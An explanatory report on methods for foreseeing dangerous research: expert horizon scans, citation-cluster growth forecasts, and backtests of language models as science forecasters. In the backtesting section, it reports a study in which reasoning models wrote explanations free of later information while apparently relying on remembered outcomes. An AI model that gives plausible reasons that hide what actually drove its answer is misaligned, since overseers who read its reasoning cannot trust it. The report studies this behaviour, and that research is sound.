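Some people score generously and others don't, so organisers can't simply average the scores. In a scan of bioengineering, participants scored issues from 1 to 1,000, and the organisers converted each score like this:

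Standardised score = (score − that person's average) ÷ that person's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread around her average. If one participant averages 700 with a standard deviation of 100, her 800 becomes a standardized score of 1. A harsher colleague who averages 300 with a standard deviation of 50 also gets a 1 for a 350.

Scans give higher scores to novel issues, so a grave danger that everyone already knows about will score badly. A funding agency therefore shouldn't read a scan as a ranking of the most dangerous research.

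### The Cambridge scans of bioengineering

The scans most relevant to catastrophic hazards come from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its partners. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm et al., 2017) began with 70 issues from 27 participants in Britain and the United States, and narrowed them to 34 and then 20. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam et al., 2020) repeated the exercise with 38 participants from 13 countries, who narrowed 83 issues to 41 and then 20.

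Most of the 40 issues are not catastrophic. The 2017 list includes better photosynthesis in crops and 3D-printed body parts. A few issues come closer to catastrophe, such as microbes with an altered genetic code. Viruses could not easily infect these microbes, so they might grow unchecked in the wild. The 2020 participants listed the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, and warned that better protein design could yield more lethal agents.

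Kemp and colleagues report progress on several of the 2017 issues. Participants had expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and in November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited (Kemp and colleagues give the year as 2019). Militaries kept funding bioengineering, and scientists increased plant yields by improving photosynthesis. Participants had also listed "platform" technologies, which let developers adapt one vaccine or drug design to many diseases. By May 2020, such platforms had produced many of the COVID-19 vaccines in testing.

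This list is encouraging, but it covers only four of the 20 issues, and Kemp and colleagues give no such account of the other 16. The last example is also only a partial success, because the 2017 participants expected pandemic platforms to be among the issues most relevant in more than ten years, after 2027. They named the right technology but were wrong about the date by at least seven years. Wintle and colleagues had admitted that "relevance" was a subjective and fuzzy measure, so it is hard to hold the participants to that date. But if the technology had been a hazard, an agency that trusted the date would have been unprepared.

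The two lists also differ substantially. Half of the 2020 participants were new, and a wider definition of bioengineering let in two issues that the earlier one would have excluded. All the research behind another issue, electronic probes that imitate nerve cells, had appeared in the three years since the first scan. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from changes in the science and how much from the choice of participants. Running two separate panels in the same year would settle that, and the expense would be small relative to the stakes of the decisions that might depend on the answer.

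Laboratory automation has come up repeatedly in these scans. Participants in 2017 expected automated tools for designing and testing organisms to matter in five to ten years. Those in 2020 expected outsourcing to "cloud labs", where robots run experiments for remote customers, to matter within five. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, describes another scan, on AI in biology. It warns that cloud labs may allow fully automated research within a decade, with no human present to notice that the work is harmful. The repetition is useful to a regulator, but none of the three forecasts names an event that would prove it right or wrong.

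### What became of the issues from 2009

In *Ten Years On*, the best-known check on a scan, the conservation researchers reviewed the 15 issues from their first exercise. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones as environmental sensors, had widespread effects. They rated the effects of six others as moderate and one as low, and found that three issues had not emerged.

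The reviewers briefly summarised what had happened with each issue. They counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used another round of private scoring to judge how much its importance had changed. They also surveyed conservation organisations and found that in 2010 about three-quarters had not heard of microplastic pollution as an issue, which is good evidence that the panel had spotted it early.

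The panel was right about 5 of the 15 issues (33%), 11 (73%) or 12 (80%), depending on where one draws the line. Six were rated "moderate", so the result depends mostly on what that word means, and the people who assigned the ratings were grading their own scan. Article counts are more objective, but they measure attention, and the number of scientific papers on almost everything grew over that decade. Kemp and colleagues cite a similar figure from medicine, where a review of an old Delphi study found it had been right on 14 of 18 developments.

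### Species that did or didn't arrive

A scan of invasive species provides a clearer test, because people can see whether a species has arrived. In 2013, experts reviewed 591 species not established in Great Britain and listed 92 that might arrive within ten years, settle and harm wildlife. In *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) checked what had happened by the end of 2022. Many of these researchers had worked on the original scan, but they relied on national sighting records.

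Thirty-one of the 92 had arrived, including nine of the experts' top ten. Peyton and colleagues conclude that horizon scanning is a successful way to predict arrivals, but their data also yield some less favorable figures.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten species that arrived | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| All listed species that arrived | 31 of 92 | 34% |
| Listed species that arrived and settled | 9 of 92 | 10% |
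| All recorded arrivals that were on the list | 31 of 143 | 22% |
| The same, leaving out unlisted arrivals thought harmless | 31 of 77 | 40% |
| The same, also leaving out those of uncertain effect | 31 of 55 | 56% |

The first two rows measure the precision of the list, and the last three measure its sensitivity. Another 112 non-native species that were not on the list also reached Britain. The experts had tried to list only harmful species, so not all 112 count as misses. A quick review found that 24 may do harm and that the effects of another 22 are uncertain, which gives the sensitivity range of 40% to 56%. This range slightly understates how well the experts did, because some of the evidence of harm appeared after 2013.

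The scores can also be checked for calibration. The experts rated 46 species "very likely" to arrive, the highest score on a five-point scale, and 22 of those, a little under half, arrived.

Even deciding whether a species has arrived takes some judgment. Peyton and colleagues counted any animal that had entered the wild, whether or not it bred, and they counted a lionfish from one sighting without a specimen. Listing a species may also have raised the number of recorded arrivals, because people look harder for a species after a warning. But a warning can also help keep a species from settling. The government issued an alert for the yellow-legged hornet after the scan, the first one appeared in 2016, and by 2023 teams had destroyed 109 nests. The hornet has not settled, so counting only settled species would score the experts as wrong even though their warning worked.

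*Horizon-scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity* (Roy, Rorke et al., 2025) reports the latest British scan, which lists 145 species. Experts scored each species from 1 to 5 for arrival, settlement and impact, then multiplied the three scores, for a maximum of 125. The participants mentioned the hornet and the raccoon as past successes. They also asked for a review of species that had arrived without being listed, such as the blood cockle. That review would reveal more about the method than the successes do.

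### A fairer test

A hit rate is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Peyton and colleagues don't report how many of the 499 species that the experts considered and dropped also arrived, but their data allow a rough comparison with a simple rule that ignores the experts' ranking and picks those of the 92 species that had been found in Britain before 2013 without settling. Their statistical model estimates a 51.6% chance that these species would arrive again, against 22.6% for the rest. Since 19 of the 31 arrivals had been found before, about 37 of the 92 species must have been. Picking only those 37 would have been right about half the time, similar to the 53% for the experts' top 30.

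The rule has two unfair advantages, because it chooses from a list the experts had already made and the researchers found the pattern after the outcomes were known. The experts also did far better than the rule in their top ten. Still, much of the apparent foresight further down the list may simply be the knowledge that past events tend to recur.

A fair test of a horizon scan for research hazards would have to begin on the day the panel finishes its list. Someone would draw up a second list of the same length by a fixed rule, such as choosing the topics whose number of papers had grown fastest over the past two years. The organisers would write down what would count as each issue coming true, then mix the two lists without showing which issue came from which. Years later, graders with no stake in the scan would judge whether each issue had come true. To count the panel's misses, a separate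 group that had seen neither list would name the most important developments of the period, and the organisers would check how many of them the panel had listed.

One scan would not be enough to compare the panel with the rule. If the panel is right 40% of the time and the rule 30%, a test would need roughly 350 issues on each list for a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about 18 scans of 20 issues, which would take about 50 years at the Cambridge researchers' planned rate of one every three years. Organisers could collect enough issues sooner by pooling scans from many fields, provided they all wrote their issues in a form that someone can grade.

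### When experts expected a capability too late

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that avoided much of this vagueness by asking for dates and probabilities. The institute, which studies how well people predict, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would do as well as the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about fixing problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match that team. (One chart in the summary asks when AI would "outperform" the team instead of matching it, so the question was not perfectly sharp either.)

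The median expert had also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed this test. After o3 had passed, Parry and colleagues questioned a later panel for the same institute and got a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader kind of disaster, not the 1.5% that the earlier forecast implied. The two panels were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people's answers to hypothetical questions may not match what they say once the event has happened. An agency that bases its plans on such answers should ask again after the event.

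Experts were sometimes too slow to see what AI can do, but Parry's panel greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a real laboratory. A model can pass a written test without being much use to a beginner at the bench, so a forecaster who treats the two as one capability will misjudge at least one of them.

### Using AI to scan

Software has helped with scanning for some time. Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System gathers news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases, and registered users promote the important reports. It once found a report of a herpes virus at a British oyster farm that had bought used equipment from a diseased farm in France. Australia then began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. This was a success, but the system detected an outbreak that had already happened, which is easier than foreseeing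 one.

Language models could do more of the reading for horizon scans. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) explains why that would help in health research. Early signals are often in "grey literature", meaning reports and other documents outside the academic journals, and there is far too much of it. Scanners search and filter at the same time, so nobody can repeat their search exactly or predict how long it will take. The researchers were building open-source tools for every step of a scan and were still validating them in April 2025. Such tools could save a great deal of labour, but a faster search doesn't by itself make a scan's predictions more accurate.

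In their chapter on method, Wintle and colleagues expect AI to allow searches free from the biases of the people who do them now. That seems too hopeful, because a model is biased towards whatever people have written about most. It would also miss work that isn't online, or that is paywalled or classified, some of which experts hear about at conferences. A language model should still do better than keyword software at finding dangers that don't have a name yet.

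Adding a model to an expert panel would be easy, because participants already submit issues anonymously. The organisers could include a few issues from a model and count how many reach the shortlist and how many are new to the experts. This would show whether experts find the model's ideas new and plausible, but not whether the ideas come true. Having today's models redo the 2009 scan wouldn't show that either, because their training data already covers what happened later with issues such as microplastics.

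## Finding new research fields in publication and patent data

Expert panels can discuss only the developments that their members have noticed. Software can also scan for developments by tracing citations across the whole published literature. A cluster of recent papers that cite one another heavily indicates an active topic and is called a research front. Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science database, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences released their twelfth joint report on fast-moving fronts in December 2025.

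A government would like such a system to detect a dangerous line of research early, but existing systems instead predict how fast a field will grow.

### Sorting papers into clusters

The basic method treats each paper as a point and each citation as a line between two points. An algorithm then sorts the points into clusters so that more lines fall inside clusters than a random sorting would produce.

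The Map of Science is a public website that groups the world's research into clusters. It is run by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that citations alone can put unrelated papers together because one happened to cite the other. Since December 2025, ETO has also compared the text of titles and abstracts. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and ETO combines these similarities with the citation links before running the clustering algorithm. It then breaks up any cluster with fewer than 50 documents and moves those documents to the larger cluster with the closest links. This gives about 92,000 clusters, most with hundreds of papers.

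The algorithm is partly random, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO reduces this problem by ignoring links that make the clusters change a lot from run to run.

### Predicting growth three years ahead

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, tried to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally fast. They measured each cluster's share of all papers, so that the general rise in publishing would not count as growth:

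Annual growth = (share in the final year ÷ highest share so far)^(1 ÷ years between the two) − 1

They called growth exceptional if it exceeded 8% a year. To qualify, a cluster whose share is at its peak when the forecast is made must increase that share by more than 26% in three years. A cluster that peaked two years before the forecast must end those three years more than 47% above its peak.

They tested ten indicators and kept four. These were how new the cluster's papers are, how recently its share peaked, how many of its papers appear in 250 leading journals, and whether its papers have begun to cite newer work than before. They expressed each indicator in standard deviations from the average and added them up:

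Score = 0.473 × newness + 0.292 × recent peak + 0.113 × leading journals + 0.100 × newer references

A cluster's size added almost nothing to these four predictors, but its age mattered a great deal. Among clusters with at least 20 papers a year, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 later grew exceptionally. Of the 13,150 that had peaked more than five years earlier, only four did.

The benchmark came from Foresight Using Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a program that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2017 to see whether software could give early warning of new technologies. FUSE struggled to define a good forecast. After consulting users, it borrowed a standard from forecasts of major storms three days ahead, where about one warning in three is right (a precision of 33%) and forecasters catch about half the storms (a recall of 50%). The critical success index combines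 the two:

Critical success index = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts + missed events)

If there are 100 storms, such forecasters issue 150 warnings and get 50 right, so the index is 50 ÷ (50 correct warnings + 100 false alarms + 50 missed storms), or 25%. A system that meets this benchmark has matched the weather service's score on a different task, which doesn't show that it predicts science better than human experts or a rival method.

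Klavans and colleagues' forecasts from 2014 to 2017 met the benchmark in six of nine fields:

| Field | Clusters that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall | Met benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 98 | 42% | 62% | Yes |
| Computing | 172 | 43% | 65% | Yes |
| Applied physics | 139 | 46% | 68% | Yes |
| Medicine | 113 | 35% | 51% | Yes |
| Infectious disease | 21 | 31% | 43% | No |
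| Engineering | 163 | 34% | 50% | Yes |
| Sustainability | 134 | 31% | 46% | No |
| Basic physics | 10 | 36% | 50% | Yes |
| Law, politics, economics and management | 155 | 20% | 30% | No |

Fewer than 4% of these clusters grew exceptionally, so the forecasts were far better than guessing. But the forecasts for infectious disease, the field that matters most for pandemics, narrowly failed. The model issued 29 alerts in that field, nine of them correct, and missed 12 of the 21 clusters that grew exceptionally. Its infectious disease forecasts did pass on a second set of clusters, but the researchers had built that set in 2019, partly from citations made after 2014. Such leakage of later information into a test inflates a forecaster's score.

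Some choices also made the main results look better. The researchers set the number of alerts at 1.5 times the number of clusters that grew. Nobody knows in advance how many will grow, although past years would give a fair estimate. The researchers also fitted the four weights to forecasts from 2013 and 2014 and then reported results for 2014, which probably made little difference because there were so few weights. Leaving out clusters with fewer than 20 papers a year improved the results much more. With those clusters included, the index stayed below 25% in every year.

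### How the model did in use

In *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (2021), Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues applied almost the same formula to a larger collection that included Chinese-language journals. Its citation links were sparser, which made clusters harder to define. In tests on past years, the critical success index averaged 17%. If a model issues as many alerts as there are fast-growing clusters, an index of 17% means that about 29% of its alerts are right.

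The Map of Science used this model, and over time only about 10% of its alerts were correct, according to ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*. In the data ETO later used to train a replacement, just under 9% of clusters grew that fast. The two figures may cover different sets of clusters, but they suggest the old model was hardly better than picking clusters at random.

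In 2026 ETO replaced the old method with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, its publication history, its share of preprints and how many countries collaborate in it. ETO trained the network on forecasts from each year between 2015 and 2022, with data going back to 2000. It trained on 80% of the clusters and tested on the rest, and it reports "huge gains in predictive power" over the old method. But an analyst can no longer trace an alert to four simple weights.

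The test clusters come from the same years as the training clusters, so the test doesn't show how well the network predicts later years. If ETO used the clusters it has had since December 2025, the test also has leakage, because papers published after each forecast year helped to form those clusters. A better test will be possible after 2028, when the current forecasts for 2026 to 2028 can be checked. The old model performed poorly in use, which is a good reason to wait for that result before relying on the new one.

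Other researchers look for new topics without clusters. Gu and Krenn (2024) trained a neural network to predict which pairs of scientific concepts not yet studied together will lead to highly cited work. This could help find hazards, since combining two harmless lines of research can create danger, and the method can work before a field exists. But even 10,000 concepts make about 50 million pairs, and the network predicts citations, not harm. Another system, Cosmos 1.0, uses Wikipedia to list 100 fast-rising technologies. The examples in CSET's *Wikipedia-based AI model reveals the 100 technologies to watch* (2026) are reinforcement learning, blockchain and 3D printing, which governments already know about.

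### What patents add, and when

Companies often patent work that they never describe in a journal. ETO's new Map of Patents sorts patents from 107 authorities into more than 116,000 clusters, using citations, similar wording and the category codes that examiners assign. According to the map's *Documentation*, it includes applications that offices have not granted and may refuse, because these still show what companies are trying to do. A hazard forecaster could see from patents that a difficult laboratory method is turning into a product that less skilled people can use, which affects whether someone could use a result for harm.

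Patent data arrives late because most offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing, and a decision to grant it can take years more. ETO bases its growth rating for patent clusters on granted patents only, so the rating lags further. ETO's map also leaves out secret patents, so a 1930s version would have lacked Szilard's patent on the chain reaction once the Admiralty had it.

Papers appear sooner than patents, but they also lag behind the research. ETO's *Map of Science* was updated on 15 October 2026, but ETO advises caution about data from the last one or two years because its sources are still incomplete. A three-year forecast based on data up to the end of 2025 had therefore lost more than nine months of warning by that date.

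### Why growth is a poor guide to danger

Most fast-growing fields are harmless. In 2014, the computing clusters that Klavans and colleagues ranked highest for growth included wireless charging for electric cars and detecting events from Twitter posts. About 5% of the Map's clusters, or roughly 4,600, have a growth alert, according to ETO's *Documentation*. If danger were unrelated to growth, an agency that examined only those clusters would miss about 95% of the dangerous ones.

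Dangerous research can also be too small for the method to detect. The two ferret experiments on H5N1 produced two papers in 2012, which would have joined an existing influenza cluster without changing its size much. Between full updates, ETO adds new papers only to existing clusters, so a new field can't appear until the next full update. Klavans and colleagues describe how existing clusters might hide a breakthrough. When a practical way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, appeared in 2004, groups that already studied graphite and carbon nanotubes took it up quickly. New clusters formed only later, around uses such as batteries.

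The Map leaves out classified work, unpublished work, and papers available only in journals based in China. An agency that relied on it would learn most about researchers who share their work openly.

Growth forecasts could still help estimate one part of a hazard forecast, the chance that another laboratory would reach the same result if an agency refused to fund the research. That chance should be higher when more laboratories are entering the field.

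### Labelling clusters by hazard

To find dangerous fields and not just growing ones, each cluster would need a hazard label. ETO already labels clusters by subject. A classifier tags each article that concerns, for example, robotics, and the cluster gets the robotics label if at least 10% of its recent articles are tagged. A hazard label could work the same way, with a language model scoring each paper against the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy.

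Labelling a cluster as dangerous only when at least 10% of its papers are suspicious would miss most of the important cases, since two dangerous papers in a cluster of 400 make up 0.5%. Labelling it for a single suspicious paper would catch too many harmless clusters. A screen with 99% specificity would wrongly flag at least one paper in 98% of harmless clusters of that size. It would flag an average of four papers per harmless cluster, and six or more in about one cluster in five, so two dangerous papers on top of four false alarms would not stand out. A cluster with 40 dangerous papers would be easy to spot. Labels of this kind can find a field devoted to dangerous work, but finding an isolated dangerous experiment requires checking individual papers.

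Labeling the cluster as a whole would take less work. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters, a language model writes each cluster's title and summary from its subject fields, key phrases and the titles of ten core papers. Core papers are those with the strongest links to the rest of the cluster, so an unusual and dangerous paper is unlikely to be among them. ETO also warns that the language model may invent details. Searching for hazardous terms is another option, but CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* notes that such searches take a lot of work to maintain and can become outdated.

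Clusters may also fail to capture dangerous research as a topic. In *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*, Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) found that maps of biomedical papers represent some topics much less well than others. Papers with potential for misuse may cover different organisms and methods and rarely cite one another, which would scatter them across the map. Bascur, Costas and Verberne (2024) later explored whether building a map from other kinds of data changes which topics it represents well. A map designed around hazards might work better, but its designers would first need a reliable list of hazardous papers to test it on.

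Labels given to clusters of papers would be difficult to check later, because the clusters can change. When ETO rebuilt its clusters in December 2025, the new ones did not correspond one-to-one with the old ones. If someone forecast that "cluster 5,000 will become dangerous by 2028", that cluster might no longer exist when the forecast was scored. Saving the list of papers in the cluster would preserve what the forecast referred to.

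### When a field goes silent

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to read foreign journals. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on it in secret, and that spring he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

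Flyorov was right about the secrecy. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers from journals in 1940, as Szilard had urged, to keep the results from Germany. The Soviet government restarted its uranium research later in 1942, but its spies had already reported on the British bomb project in 1941, so it is hard to say how much Flyorov's letter mattered.

A growth model might well have identified fission as a new field in 1939, when physicists published roughly a hundred papers on it. By 1942, when the work was becoming most dangerous, the same model would have ranked fission as a declining field.

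An absence of papers is good evidence only when we would otherwise expect many. If papers on a topic appear at random at an average of two a year, about 14% of years will have none. At an average of a hundred a year, a year with none would almost never happen by chance. Even then, most declines have ordinary causes. In Klavans and colleagues' data for 2011, more than half of all clusters had passed their peak over five years earlier. If chance caused an unexplained silence in only one cluster in 1,000 each year, the Map's 92,000 clusters would still produce about 92 false alarms a year.

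An AI system could narrow these down by checking whether a field's authors had all stopped publishing at about the same time and moved to the same employer. Klavans and colleagues say they have no indicators for when researchers leave a field together, and they consider this a promising subject for research. The data lag would also make detection harder, because recent years are always incomplete and every field seems to go quiet at the end of the record. A system that waited one or two years for the missing papers would detect a silence about as late as Flyorov did.

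## Testing forecasters on discoveries already made

Klavans and colleagues tested their growth model by giving it publication data up to 2014 and comparing its forecasts with what had happened by 2017. Researchers could run the same kind of test, called a backtest, on a hazard forecaster, using discoveries already made. They would get a score in weeks instead of years, and nobody would have to do dangerous research to check the answers.

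A backtest is fair only if the forecaster has no information from after the date of the forecast. This is hard to ensure for a language model, because its training data may describe the discovery and its consequences. Because of this leakage, a model can score well by recalling outcomes rather than predicting them.

### Using the knowledge cutoff

The simplest protection is to test a model only on events from after its knowledge cutoff. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, write this as a rule with three dates:

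Knowledge cutoff ≤ last date of the evidence < date of the outcome

Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2025 and a virus study came out in September 2026. Researchers can give the model everything that was public by June 2026 and ask it to predict the study's results. They can't use a study published in September 2025, because the model may have read it.

The newest models have the fewest usable events, because little has happened since their cutoffs. A developer's stated cutoff is also approximate, since a model's knowledge can stop at different dates for different topics. And if the model can search the web, it may find pages that were updated after the forecast date. Ma and colleagues handle this with a second program that removes anything too recent from each search result before the model reads it. The program isn't given the question, so it can't pass on the answer. In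 an audit, 1.37% of the search results still contained later information. Their evidence also runs up to the day before each outcome, so their scores measure forecasts made one day ahead, but a research funder needs forecasts made years ahead.

### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could follow an instruction to ignore everything after a certain date, researchers could test its forecasting on any past event. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling nine models to answer 477 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus using only knowledge from before 2023. Of these questions, 201 had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both groups.

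The models did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The newer questions were not noticeably harder for human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.243 on them and 0.232 on the older ones (lower is better). On questions from the last three months of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. The two did about equally well on questions that came after both cutoffs.

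Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it used later information. Models trained to reason at length gave explanations free of later information 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models. They had apparently learned to give plausible arguments for answers they already had.

The instruction worked worst on politics, where it closed 33% of the gap, and best on business, where it closed 91%. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a hazard backtest that relied on the instruction would be badly distorted, because leakage would help the model most on the famous dangerous cases. The ferret experiments on H5N1, for example, made news around the world, unlike an ordinary flu study from the same year. The model would seem able to tell dangerous research from harmless research when it was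 only remembering the news coverage.

Economists have found the same problem. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98% of the time for quarters after 2010 but before its actual training cutoff, and only 40% of the time for later quarters. They also prove that once a model has seen an outcome, it is impossible to tell from a correct answer alone whether it came from skill or memory. A poor answer is no more informative, since the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know.

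Removing names is not a reliable fix either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter, from the transcript of an investor call with all names, numbers and dates removed. It would probably recognise the ferret experiments without the words "H5N1" and "ferret".

### Measuring what leaked

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, try to measure leakage rather than assume there is none. They split a model's explanation into individual claims, find out when each claim became public, and estimate how much each one moved the forecast. Their estimate uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the forecast from adding a claim, across every order in which the claims could be added.

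Leakage rate = weight of the claims from after the forecast date ÷ weight of all the claims

If three claims have weights of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the last uses information from after the forecast date, the leakage rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 10%. A leaked detail that made no difference to the forecast does not increase the leakage rate.

They tested three models on 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs:

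| What the model was given | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction about the date | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Search limited by date | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| The same search, with every claim checked | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Searching made leakage worse even though the search engine had a date limit, because web pages carry wrong dates and people edit them after publication. On another 827 questions, settled after every model's cutoff, date-limited search alone produced leakage of 17% to 19%, so testing only on events after the cutoff is not enough if the model can search. Checking the claims cut leakage to between 3% and 4%.

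The method can assess only the claims a model writes down. Li and colleagues found that knowledge of the outcome can improve a forecast without appearing in the explanation, so the 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 is best read as a minimum.

### How well models forecast science

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a backtest built specifically for science. It covers 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. Those in the natural sciences come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI from popular papers and benchmark results. A language model turned the abstracts into 17,429 questions of four types, and another model and some human reviewers checked them.

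The newest of the six models they tested was GPT-5.4, with a cutoff of August 2025. On advances after that date it had these results:

| Question | GPT-5.4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 50% by chance |
| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 79.2% correct | 25% by chance |
| How would you achieve it? (free answer) | 5.04 out of 10 | None |
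| In which month will it appear? | 9.5 months late on average | None |

GPT-5.4 was good at choosing the right method from a list but did no better than a coin on whether the advance would happen. The other models did about as badly on that question, with scores between 45.3% and 52.6%. (Those are the figures in the results table. The text gives a low of 43.5%.)

Wu and colleagues point out that always answering "no" would score 57%, since 3,656 of the 6,411 yes/no questions contain a claim that they altered to make it false. This comparison slightly understates the models' performance, because their reported scores average the results on genuine and altered claims, and always answering "no" scores 50% by that measure.

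A stronger reason to doubt that the yes/no questions measure foresight is that GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, when it could have read the answers. One question asked whether a study would report a particular effect of certain opioid drugs in mice by December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered "no" because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That was sensible, but it was marked wrong because the paper existed. The altered claims have a different problem. They count as false when the original paper found something else, but another laboratory might still have found them true.

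The forecast dates were late partly because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose ten projects all looked likely to take two years, and only the one that succeeded after six months was finished in time to be included. A reasonable forecast of two years would then count as 18 months late. Even so, only 36% of GPT-5.4's dates fell within a year of the actual date, which is too imprecise for a funder deciding how urgent a warning is.

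The results on methods also need some care, because a multiple-choice question reveals that one of the listed methods works, which a reviewer of a new proposal doesn't know. When the models had to propose a method themselves, their answers were usually plausible but differed from what scientists went on to do. GPT-5.4 matched the scientists' methods best, scoring 3.3 out of 10. This fits the weaker form of Popper's objection, that the content of a discovery is hard to state in advance.

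On yes/no questions about 100 advances in AI, human participants answered 73% correctly, while GPT-4o, an older model, answered 52.5% correctly with the same evidence. Participants were told to skip any advance they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised. Nobody ran this comparison with GPT-5.4, so it is unclear whether people still have an advantage.

Limited knowledge explains some of the errors. Giving the models more papers from before the cutoff improved their forecasts, but large errors remained. The models were also overconfident on the yes/no questions. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 16 to 31 percentage points. An agency would have to correct for this overconfidence before using the models' probabilities to set a threshold.

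*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make research decisions rather than predict single events. Its 500 tasks cover four areas of AI research. In some, the model must choose which direction will gain momentum over the next three or six months, or which obstacle is holding a field back. The model works from a fixed library of papers published before the cutoff, without web access. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, alone and as part of systems that plan and search in several steps.

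Those systems gave answers that were easier to trace to evidence, but the answers matched later developments only modestly better than those of the models alone, and not on every task. The systems often cited relevant papers but forecast the wrong thing, so a hazard reviewer should not take good citations as a sign of a good forecast. ForeSci includes only developments that earlier papers had hinted at. That is fair to the models but leaves out the surprises that a hazard forecaster most needs to catch.

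In both tests the forecaster answers questions that someone else wrote. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, had models write whole research proposals and then looked for matches among papers published later. A hazard forecaster could similarly describe the dangerous results it expects from a field, and researchers could search the later literature for them. But their scoring counts only the best match for each proposal. A hazard test would also have to count the warnings that matched nothing, or a forecaster could score well by predicting everything.

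Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5.4, but nobody appears to have published those models' scores on CUSP or ForeSci. The poor results come from early 2026 models, so they may understate what newer ones can do.

### A model that stops in 1930

Training a model only on old text should keep out any information about later events. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a similar project with an earlier cutoff.

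Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable it found each one:

Surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is expected as the world moved away from what people in 1930 knew, but it does not test foresight, because talkie may have been reacting to the modern vocabulary of the descriptions rather than to the events. A better test would pair each real event with an invented one described in the same style and count how often talkie found the real one less surprising.

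Talkie's answers to direct questions are not much use as forecasts. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...*, talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in ten days in 2026. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. It also rated a second world war unlikely, though it named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey Guy Imaginable* reports that another user got a prediction of world war in 1936. Because talkie's answers vary from run to run, a tester would have to ask the same question hundreds of times and count how often each answer appears.

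The warning about China and Japan can't count as foresight anyway, because later information had leaked into the training data. Talkie has details of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some documents probably carried the wrong date, and some old books had newer introductions or footnotes. The developers also used Claude, a modern model, to train talkie to hold conversations, which could also have introduced modern ideas.

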